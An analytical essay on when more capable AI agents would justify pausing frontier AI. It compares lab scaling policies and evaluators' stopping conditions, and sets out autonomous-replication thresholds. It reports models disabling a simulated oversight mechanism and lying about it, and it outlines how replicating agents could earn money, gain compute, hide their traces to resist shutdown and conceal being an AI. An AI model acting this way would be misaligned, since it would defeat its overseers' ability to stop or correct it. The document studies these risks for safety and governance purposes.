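# Should more capable AI agents lead developers to pause frontier AI?

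## What a pause is and how an agent's abilities could justify one

In a pause in AI development, developers stop training AI models more capable than existing ones, or stop using such models internally, until stated conditions are met. Leading AI companies, their employees and their critics have argued for several years about whether a pause is ever justified. One common argument for a pause is that once AI agents can carry out long tasks by themselves, and some of the tasks they can do are dangerous, developers should stop until they can show that the danger is under control.

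The public debate began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause would cover only the largest training runs, and the letter expressly exempted other AI development. More than 30,000 people signed, but The Guardian (2023) reported six months later that the letter had not brought about a halt.

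### Developers, agents and evaluators

A frontier developer is a company training AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples, but the group has no clear boundary. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) loosely define frontier models as those that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the best existing models, and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. They concede that working out this average would take many judgement calls. California's legislators needed a line that a court could apply, so SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. It has a separate category for those with annual revenues above $500 million (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).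 Operations are easier to count than abilities, but the count is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

An agent is an AI model given tools and memory so that it can carry out long tasks by itself. The tools might include a web browser, a command line or a payment account. The same model can run both a chatbot that answers one question at a time and an agent that works for days. A developer or customer can therefore let an agent do more by giving it more access, without any new training.

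Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or conduct. Shevlane and colleagues see a role for the developer's own staff, for outside researchers with access to the model, and for independent auditors who judge whether it is safe to train or release. Staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. Outside evaluators used to see mostly finished products, but that has started to change. For its first Frontier Risk Report, the evaluator METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts).

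### Four meanings of "pause"

People use the word for at least four measures, which guard against different dangers.

Halting training stops more capable models from arriving. Shevlane and colleagues argue that a developer should delay a scheduled training run, or pause one under way, if test results are worrying enough. They also advise companies to prepare by lining up other projects for the idle computers and by not promising customers or investors a particular model on a particular date. A training halt leaves existing models in use, and unless it extends to research, staff can still look for better training methods.

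A halt on internal use applies to a model that already exists. Developers use new models for their own coding and experiments, sometimes well before releasing them to customers. Even without a public release, a thief could steal the model, or it could misbehave inside the company's own systems. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that labs test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a partial version of this halt, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

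A company that delays a model's release keeps it from customers but goes on training and using it, so the delay is not a pause in the strict sense. It protects the public from misuse and gives evaluators time. It does not reduce hazards inside the company, and if work there continues at full speed, the gap between what insiders have and what the public has seen will grow.

Slowing the pace, or pacing, lets capability keep growing, but more gradually. One of the AI Futures Project's options would require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. If the customers' share were raised to 100%, the rule would become a halt. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof treats pausing and slowing as different degrees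 of braking.

Press coverage often blurs the differences between a pause and other measures. When the heads of several labs called for slower progress in September 2026, a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg, *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), described this as a call for a pause. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The difference matters because evidence that supports one measure may do little to support another. If tests show that a model would be dangerous in the hands of criminals, that is a good reason to delay its release but a much weaker reason to stop training, provided that the company can keep the model secure.

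### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

*The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)* defines a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions, and its propensities as the behaviours it tends to display in real use. For example, a locksmith can open most front doors in town but is very unlikely to be a burglar. Shevlane and colleagues base their testing scheme on this distinction, with one set of tests for dangerous capabilities and another for the propensity to use them harmfully.

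An agent can have the skills a task requires but learn a different goal from the one its trainers had in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is a harmless case of misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and users did not want.

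Other laboratory results are harder to interpret. In one set of tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. This is fair evidence that the models could do this, but weaker evidence about how often they would do it under ordinary instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* assigns that kind of question to the study of propensities, which examines how often and why systems use the capabilities that could undermine control.

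An AI agent with the ability and inclination to cause harm also needs the opportunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for a loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way back: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. METR groups its findings similarly, under means, motive and opportunity. The same model could try to set up new machines for itself if it ran an agent with access to cloud computing, but not if it ran a customer service chatbot.

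Safeguards can reduce a model's propensity to do harm or its opportunity to do so. Developers use training to shape what a model tends to do, and monitoring, security and access limits to catch or contain it when training falls short. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a misaligned system might still stay under control if those other measures are good enough. So an agent does serious harm when it is able and disposed to, and the safeguards around it fail. In cases of misuse, a person supplies the bad intention and the model only has to comply.

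Propensities are difficult to measure, and Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a cautious rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. They ask a developer that wants to deploy such a model for very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. A developer that could supply both could meet these requirements without pausing.

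### The argument for a conditional pause

Written out in full, the case for a pause rests on three premises:

1. **Capability:** agents have passed a level of ability at which they could do very serious harm.
2. **Safeguards:** existing safeguards do not make that danger acceptable.
3. **Total risk:** stopping would leave the world facing less risk than carrying on.

If all the premises are true, developers have a strong reason to pause. The pause is conditional because that reason no longer applies once any premise stops being true, most likely because safeguards have caught up with agents' abilities. The argument covers only risk, so someone could accept every premise and still think a pause isn't worth the delay to new medicines and other benefits.

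Of the premises listed, more capable agents bear directly only on the capability premise. Companies' policies express this premise as a threshold, a level of capability at which the policy requires a stated response. One long-standing candidate is an agent's ability to fund, copy and maintain itself without human help. Capability thresholds are attractive because, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)*, a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, though they are only an imperfect proxy for it. The debate therefore has many more numbers about what agents can do than about anything else, and people can easily mistake a jump in those numbers for the whole argument for a pause.

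Assessing the safeguards premise requires evidence on how often models misbehave in realistic work, whether monitors notice, and whether the company's security would stop a model from getting out. A developer can try to rebut the premise with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The research to draw on is still limited. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged the overall case "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over from the laboratory to real deployment. The verdict covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The weak grade is also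 no reason for comfort, because Uuk and colleagues attribute it to flaws in the tests and not to reassuring results.

Greater capability affects this premise indirectly. Amodei argues that a group of agents no more misaligned than some already seen, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage, so a safeguard failure rate that is tolerable today may not be tolerable next year. Tests also become less trustworthy when models can tell them from real use. Still, a developer might improve its safeguards faster than its models, and a capability score cannot show whether it has.

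Which risks are "acceptable" is also a question of values, and there is no agreed answer. Two people could agree on every fact about an agent and its safeguards and still disagree about whether the remaining danger justifies a pause. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which regulators would tolerate roughly a 1% chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. It admits that this is far higher than the risk allowed by the American aviation standard of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

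The total-risk premise depends on what the rest of the world does. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a simple model of two countries racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival will rush anyway, the first country raises the risk from 50% to 60% by stopping, but if the rival will hold back too, stopping cuts the risk from 50% to 10%. These figures are only illustrative. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, and the rival's conduct determines whether stopping raises or lowers the risk.

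For a single developer, Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where the company slows down only as much as its lead over competitors allows, from dropping out of the race. A company that drops out can devote more of its resources to safety research and might ease the pressure on others, but the companies still in the race continue to create the risk it wanted to avoid.

Felipecalerof argues that chips and training methods would keep improving during a six-month pause in large training runs, so developers could make a bigger jump when it ended. This stored-up progress is known as an overhang. In the worst case, the pause would use up time while models were fairly harmless and leave less time once they were dangerous. This objection applies to short, early pauses, and is weaker against a pause that also restrained research or lasted until safeguards had improved.

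At the end of November 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also wrote that he believed safe development was possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The next day, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. He expects that getting the risk very low will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Both men think the models are becoming dangerous, but they disagree about how long good safeguards will take and what China would do in the meantime. Higher scores on tests of agents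 would not resolve either disagreement.

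## What labs and evaluators say would make them stop

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy on what they will do as their models become able to cause serious harm. Whether any of them has promised to stop, and when, depends on a few words in each policy. Anthropic's needs the closest reading because it first set a plain duty to pause, which the company has since made depend on its rivals.

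### The duty to pause in Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and organised it around if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of capability, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. It required better protection against theft of the model and misuse by customers. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what such models could do.

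Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. No capability alone would have required a pause. Work could continue on a model that passed the ASL-3 threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. The policy therefore combined the capability and safeguards premises of the argument for a pause. It left out total risk, so Anthropic would have had to stop even if every competitor kept going.

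A duty like this works only if the developer notices in time that a model is nearing the threshold. Anthropic's policy called for testing its models at least every three months, with enough margin to give warning well before a model reached the level of real concern. The margin was a factor of six in effective compute, which measures training by both computing power and improvements in method. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence anyway. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic methods of drawing out a model's full ability, and a model that underperforms on a test can pass a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models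 appreciably less safe.

### Replication from threshold to checkpoint

In Anthropic's 2023 policy, one trigger for the stricter ASL-3 safeguards was an agent's ability to fund and copy itself, which the company called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). If a model had reached this threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have had to pause.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run further tests and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but the stricter standard would no longer apply automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic had chosen replication partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had come to think that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered",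 did not call for ASL-3. Anthropic had decided only that its first threshold was too low to justify that response, not that replication was harmless at any level. Its autonomy tests at the time checked whether a model could do tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, a modest bar by the standards of late 2026.

The same revision introduced a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, which Anthropic split into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. From then on, research ability largely took over the role that replication had once been meant to play in the policy.

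Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic would decide that a model was below a threshold. It replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that staff make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the threshold. A good argument for the change is that fixed tests go out of date quickly, and Anthropic was changing its most accurate ones so often that it made little sense for the board to approve each in advance. But an affirmative case is harder for outsiders to check than a score against a published pass mark, because they can only agree or disagree with it.

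After these changes, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In May 2025, Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards for help with biological and chemical weapons, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. That may well be right, but a commitment to pause until safeguards are ready is weaker than it looks if the company that made it can also change what counts as ready.

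Anthropic also had trouble applying the research threshold. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the main misalignment risks and how it had dealt with them, but not to pause. The company published such a report for Opus 4.6 anyway. Two weeks after the determination, it rewrote the whole policy.

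### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions required Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement, mainly on the ground that if one company paused alone, less careful rivals might set the pace. It replaced the requirement with one list of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do, and another of more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own.

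Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic had hoped in 2023 that a model crossing a threshold would be a public event that would persuade governments and other companies to act. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic adopted the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty weakened its case for persuading others to act.

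The higher safety levels also looked unattainable for one company. The research institute RAND had described its top security standard for stored models, meant to withstand priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the appearance of a binding promise by writing easier requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it openly dropped the promise instead. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, on balance preferred this honesty to commitments that a company would not keep in practice. GovAI also made two criticisms that seem fair. It worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and it noted that the new risk reports would still rely largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose.

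The industry recommendations list four thresholds: helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, helping capable teams to develop new ones, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and automated research. Replication is not among them. The sabotage threshold is the closest, since it concerns systems with some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. But it depends on whether a system has access to important assets, mostly inside AI companies, not on whether it can survive outside those companies.

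Under the recommendations, a developer "should make a strong argument" at each threshold that the danger is contained. The standard rises steeply. For automated research, a developer would have to show that its controls held even against its own chief executive, and that no state-backed team would become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. The recommendations do not cover what a developer should do if it cannot make the argument. Anthropic addresses that question for itself in an appendix on competitors.

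### When Anthropic would still have to delay

The appendix covers three situations. In the first, Anthropic is ahead: it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic is promising only to burn its lead, because the obligation lapses once it no longer believes that the lead is significant.

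Under the appendix, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have highly capable models, or soon will, can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall standard and delay until it does. If a single competitor has adopted a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but "will not necessarily delay".

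Neither duty to delay applies if several companies are close together and at least one of them cannot show that its models are safe, however dangerous the models are. People worried about an AI race most want someone to stop in this situation, and it seems more likely than one company having a commanding lead or every company behaving well. The duties also depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safety work, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. It promises to use its best judgement, but the appendix's wording leaves it free to continue if it lacks that evidence.

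Anthropic's policy allows it to go ahead even if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, on the argument that its own models add little to the danger from everyone else's. If it relies heavily on that argument, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and of what it has done to warn the public and governments. It must also get explicit approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of its directors. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to proceed quietly.

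### The version in force at the end of 2026

The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The three situations in its appendix are unchanged since February, but version 3.1, in April, added a passage on pausing. The passage says Anthropic may hold back in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer. Anthropic said this clarified a freedom it already had. Read strictly, it commits the company only to considering a pause, and names no condition under which the company would pause.

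The other changes mostly concern definitions and oversight. Version 3.2 gave the trust power to ask for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which now depends on whether a model could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists such a project would need. Version 3.4 revised the threshold for automated research again, after an earlier revision in April. Both duties to delay depend on this threshold, which Anthropic concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize".

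That definition soon mattered. In Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter writer quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and it did not consider its newest released model to have crossed. Under the 2023 policy, the next question would have been whether the matching safeguards were ready, and if not, Anthropic would have had to pause. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to a programme of work:

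- ambitious research projects on security;
- central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats from staff or from other AI systems;
- systematic assessments of how its models tend to behave;
- internal testing that finds more ways round its safeguards than the participants in its public bug bounty programmes do.

It must also report on all of this, subject to outside review. A delay would follow only if one of the situations in the appendix also applied. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination, so its answer on that point was not yet public.

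The decision rests mainly with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, who make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models. They assess an argument more than a set of scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Another is that safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a severe and general misalignment that nobody had discovered. The case therefore depends heavily on a separate claim that such a misalignment is very unlikely. Two competent reviewers could weigh those claims differently, and the policy sets no level of doubt at which the company must stop.

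Amodei promised in November 2026, writing about safe development, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is broader than anything in the policy and, unlike the appendix, does not depend on competitors. But it has no test, deadline or outside judge, and an essay does not bind the company the way even a voluntary policy does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If so, it is hard to know what evidence would change Amodei's mind.

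He has been more specific about one model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as willing to extend that delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition at least has a date, but the company itself judges whether it has been met, and the delay applies to a release. Anthropic may also set a more general condition. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), it plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development, alongside policies on dangerous releases.

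### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. In the April 2025 version, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model rated "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. Since Anthropic rewrote its policy, this is the clearest conditional promise to stop in any of the three companies' policies. But the Critical threshold is very high. For AI that improves itself, it means fully automated AI research that achieves a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it used to take.

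OpenAI has also given replication lower priority. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, replication was part of a category called model autonomy, which had its own risk levels. The 2025 version made it a "research category", which OpenAI studies but has set no threshold for. An agent that could copy and fund itself would therefore trigger no required response unless it also reached a threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions for doing so include announcing it publicly and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

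Google DeepMind initially had the most literal replication threshold of the three. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 included a level for models able to acquire resources and use them to run and sustain copies of themselves on rented hardware. If a model set off the early warning tests before safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development", or take other steps such as devising more precise tests, which left it free to respond without pausing. The February 2025 version dropped the autonomy level and added levels for reasoning that might let a model undermine human control, alongside those for misuse and AI research.

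Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the main consequence of a model reaching a threshold was that the company needed a safety case, approved by an internal governance body, before releasing it. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company also needed an approved safety case before large-scale internal use, which comes closer to a pause on that use. Google DeepMind had also written in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Anthropic made rivals' conduct part of its own policy a year later, and attracted more attention because it had more to give up.

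### What evaluators have said

METR helped popularise the idea of a written stopping condition. In September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals, it said a responsible scaling policy specifies which AI abilities a developer could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or making them more capable. It wanted developers to be prepared to pause until their protections improved. This condition for pausing is general, with no score or named test, and each developer has to fill in the details. METR does not appear to have published a fixed threshold of its own at which every developer should stop.

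Beth Barnes, METR's founder, has argued that even a 1% risk of an AI takeover would be unacceptable. One reason to set the limit so low is that a takeover would be irreversible and would affect everyone, including the great majority who had no say in taking the risk. Her limit is far stricter than the AI Futures Project's example of 1% per month. But no existing test can distinguish a 0.5% chance of takeover from a 5% chance, so the limit does not provide an observable trigger for stopping, and two evaluators who shared it could still disagree about whether a developer had exceeded it.

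An outside reviewer can publish its disagreement with Anthropic, but under the RSP its opinion does not settle whether the company has met a threshold or must delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also said that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers may not be able to settle such a disagreement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers have to take much of the basis for them on trust.

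The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, seems never to have stated a condition for pausing. This fits its role, which is to do research and inform policy rather than regulate. It has no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. It can report that a model has a dangerous ability, but ministers or the developer must decide what to do about it.

| Body | Trigger | Promised action | Who judges |
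|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | A model needs safeguards that the company cannot yet supply | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, when ahead | A highly capable model, no close competitor, and no strong argument that risk is contained | Delay development and release while the lead lasts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, when rivals are careful | A highly capable model, and a lower safety standard than competitors that can all show risk is contained | Delay until it matches them | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
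| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic stops believing that AI can be built safely | Stop | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | "High" capability without adequate safeguards | No release | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | "Critical" capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Halt further development | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
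| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | A critical capability level without an approved safety case | No release; for AI research abilities, no large-scale internal use | A governance body within the company |
| METR, 2023 | Abilities beyond what a developer's protections can handle | Developers should pause until protections improve | Each developer, under its own policy |
| UK AI Security Institute | None stated | None | Does not apply |

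## Why autonomous replication was proposed as the trigger

In 2023, autonomous replication was a leading candidate for the point at which developers should stop, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind no longer use it as a threshold in their policies. The idea developed mainly at METR, then called ARC Evals. Its researchers wanted a level of ability that they could test for in a laboratory and that an AI agent would reach before it could do catastrophic damage on its own.

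### What the agent has to do

ARC Evals' pilot study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), defines autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as an agent's ability to make money, to turn money or other resources into more computing power, and to install itself on new machines and improve itself, all without human help. To install itself, an agent has to copy its weights and its scaffolding. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them has the model. The scaffolding is the ordinary software that gives the model its tools and memory.

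An agent can meet this definition without being able to escape its developer. ARC Evals left escape out because it wanted the threshold to limit the danger even if somebody leaked or stole the weights. A thief could give the agent a copy of itself and retrain it to get the most out of its abilities. A developer with excellent security could therefore have a model above the threshold, and would be relying on that security to contain it.

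Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, sketched a more exact version the same year. He offered it as a rough personal draft and not as the organisation's official definition. In his version, somebody sets the agent up in a data centre that nobody monitors. It has a machine on which it can write and run code, access to the internet, its own weights and scaffolding, some money and a few other modest resources. From there it must:

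1. earn more than it spends on its upkeep and computing;
2. use the profit to obtain more computing power;
3. install itself on new systems and fix the faults that come up;
4. research and experiment well enough to cope with conditions that differ from its training;
5. combine all this to produce replicas with about the same resources that it started with.

The fifth requirement makes the process repeatable, because a replica that starts in the same position as the original can use the same skills to copy itself.

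Nobody can responsibly release an agent to see whether it can get rich or evade the police, so Wijk made four simplifying assumptions. The agent only has to go from one copy to a few, and evaluators assume that the process would continue at larger scales. It only has to be plausibly resilient to attempts to shut it down, which it can show either by hiding its traces or by getting computing power in several different ways. It has to cope with changes that might happen within a year, such as a website closing or a few banks tightening their checks, but not with every online service demanding biometric proof that its user is human. Where a realistic test would be illegal, dangerous or too expensive, evaluators who are unsure whether the agent would succeed assume that it would.

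Each assumption makes the test easier than real life, so an agent that fails would be unlikely to last long outside, and even one that passes might not. Wijk was not confident that either form of resilience would be enough against determined opposition. He accepted that uncertainty because he preferred a threshold that would be reached too early to one reached too late.

### Necessary and borderline tasks

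Even with those assumptions, testing for the whole threshold would be expensive and take a lot of judgement. Wijk therefore proposed shorter tasks with clear pass marks.

The "necessary" tasks are ones that almost any agent capable of ARA could do. They include finding information online, opening accounts, installing a small, older language model on a rented server and fixing a minor software bug. An agent that cannot do these things is almost certainly below the threshold. Passing all of them is only weak evidence that an agent is capable of ARA, because they do not test whether it can earn the money it needs to keep running or get past a serious obstacle.

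The "borderline" tasks are harder. One is a freelance website job worth about $2,000. Others involve running a large model efficiently across several chips, retraining a model for a new purpose, managing human contractors and carrying out simulated fraud. An agent could fail any one of these and still be capable of ARA, since there is usually another way to make money or solve a problem. But Wijk thought success at even a few might justify a more thorough investigation. He suggested that a developer could draw up a detailed list of tasks at about this level and make sure it never trained a model that anyone could turn into an agent able to pass, say, half of them.

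He also listed tasks that would show an agent had probably passed the threshold, such as founding a start-up and raising at least $1 million from reputable investors without revealing that it was an AI. He considered these impractical to test, so the scheme is much better at showing that an agent is below the threshold than above it. A developer whose model fails the necessary tasks has a good reason to continue. If the model passes most of the borderline tasks, the developer loses that reason but does not yet have proof of danger.

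### Why this seemed a good place to stop

Companies can undo most of their mistakes with AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, METR's Beth Barnes pointed out that a developer can withdraw a model from customers unless it has published the weights. The developer can also retrain the model or limit what it is allowed to do. All of these remedies depend on controlling the machines that run the model.

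Developers lose control of the machines their agents run on when the agents pay for their own or steal them. Once an agent leaves the machines it was launched on and starts replicating, "there is no single off switch", according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). How hard the agents would be to stop depends a good deal on where they are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems in data centres as technically fairly simple, but says finding many copies on home computers or a network of hijacked machines might be "effectively impossible". It also suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and freelance websites to make it harder for rogue systems to spread and gather resources.

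*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and argues that if one powerful system gets loose, humans may never regain control. That may be true of the system it imagines, which hacks humanoid robots and subdues human resistance, but it does not follow for an agent that can barely pay for its servers.

Another argument is that replicating agents might become harder to deal with over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that are better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference will replace the others. This requires copies to differ in ways that they pass on. Exact copies of fixed weights do not differ in this way, but agents that retrained themselves or rewrote their scaffolding would. Natural selection is still slow compared with deliberate design, so agents that could redesign themselves would be more worrying than agents that only multiplied.

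Barnes's less dramatic argument for the threshold is probably the best one. She told Filan (2024), in *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, an episode of his podcast on AI risk, that evaluations stop providing much safety once a model can both replicate itself and do research. Evaluators conclude that a model cannot help make a biological weapon because they have tried hard to get it to do so and failed. A model with billions of dollars and many copies of itself could try much harder, testing more tools and methods, improving itself and checking the results. The evaluators' failure would then be weak evidence of what the model might eventually manage, in biology or any other field.

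Barnes also presented replication as the *first* serious danger, but did not claim that most of the risk would come from it. A model has to be extraordinarily capable to do great damage while it is confined to one task, has few resources and cannot communicate with its other copies. A much less capable model could do such damage if it were free to gather resources and develop a plan. Similar reasoning applies to misuse. Barnes suspects that the world is as safe as it is partly because terrorist groups and rogue states cannot cheaply recruit large numbers of experts. Agents that could expand their own operations would remove that limit.

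If the danger is that nobody can recall the copies, a pause has to come before they exist, because stopping the next training run would not affect agents already running outside anyone's control. Barnes would therefore like companies to assess their most capable existing models before committing to a large training run, and estimate how far those models are from each threshold and when the safeguards will be ready. They could also train a medium-sized model first and test that. She still sees value in a warning just after a model crosses a threshold, because the harm might not follow immediately.

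### When a population of copies would grow

Whether copies multiply depends on how much they earn and how quickly people shut them down. Take an illustrative population in which each copy earns *r* dollars a day and costs *c* dollars a day to run. Starting a new copy costs *K*, and cloud companies, police and others shut down a fraction *h* of the copies each day. If the agents spend all their profit on new copies, the population's daily growth rate is:

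(*r* − *c*)/*K* − *h*

Suppose *r* is $60, *c* is $40, *K* is $400 and *h* is 3%. Each copy makes a profit of $20 a day, or one twentieth of the price of a new copy. The population therefore gains 5% a day and loses 3%, for net growth of 2%. It doubles in about 35 days, and at that rate one copy would become about 1,400 in a year. If *h* rises to 6%, the population shrinks by 1% a day.

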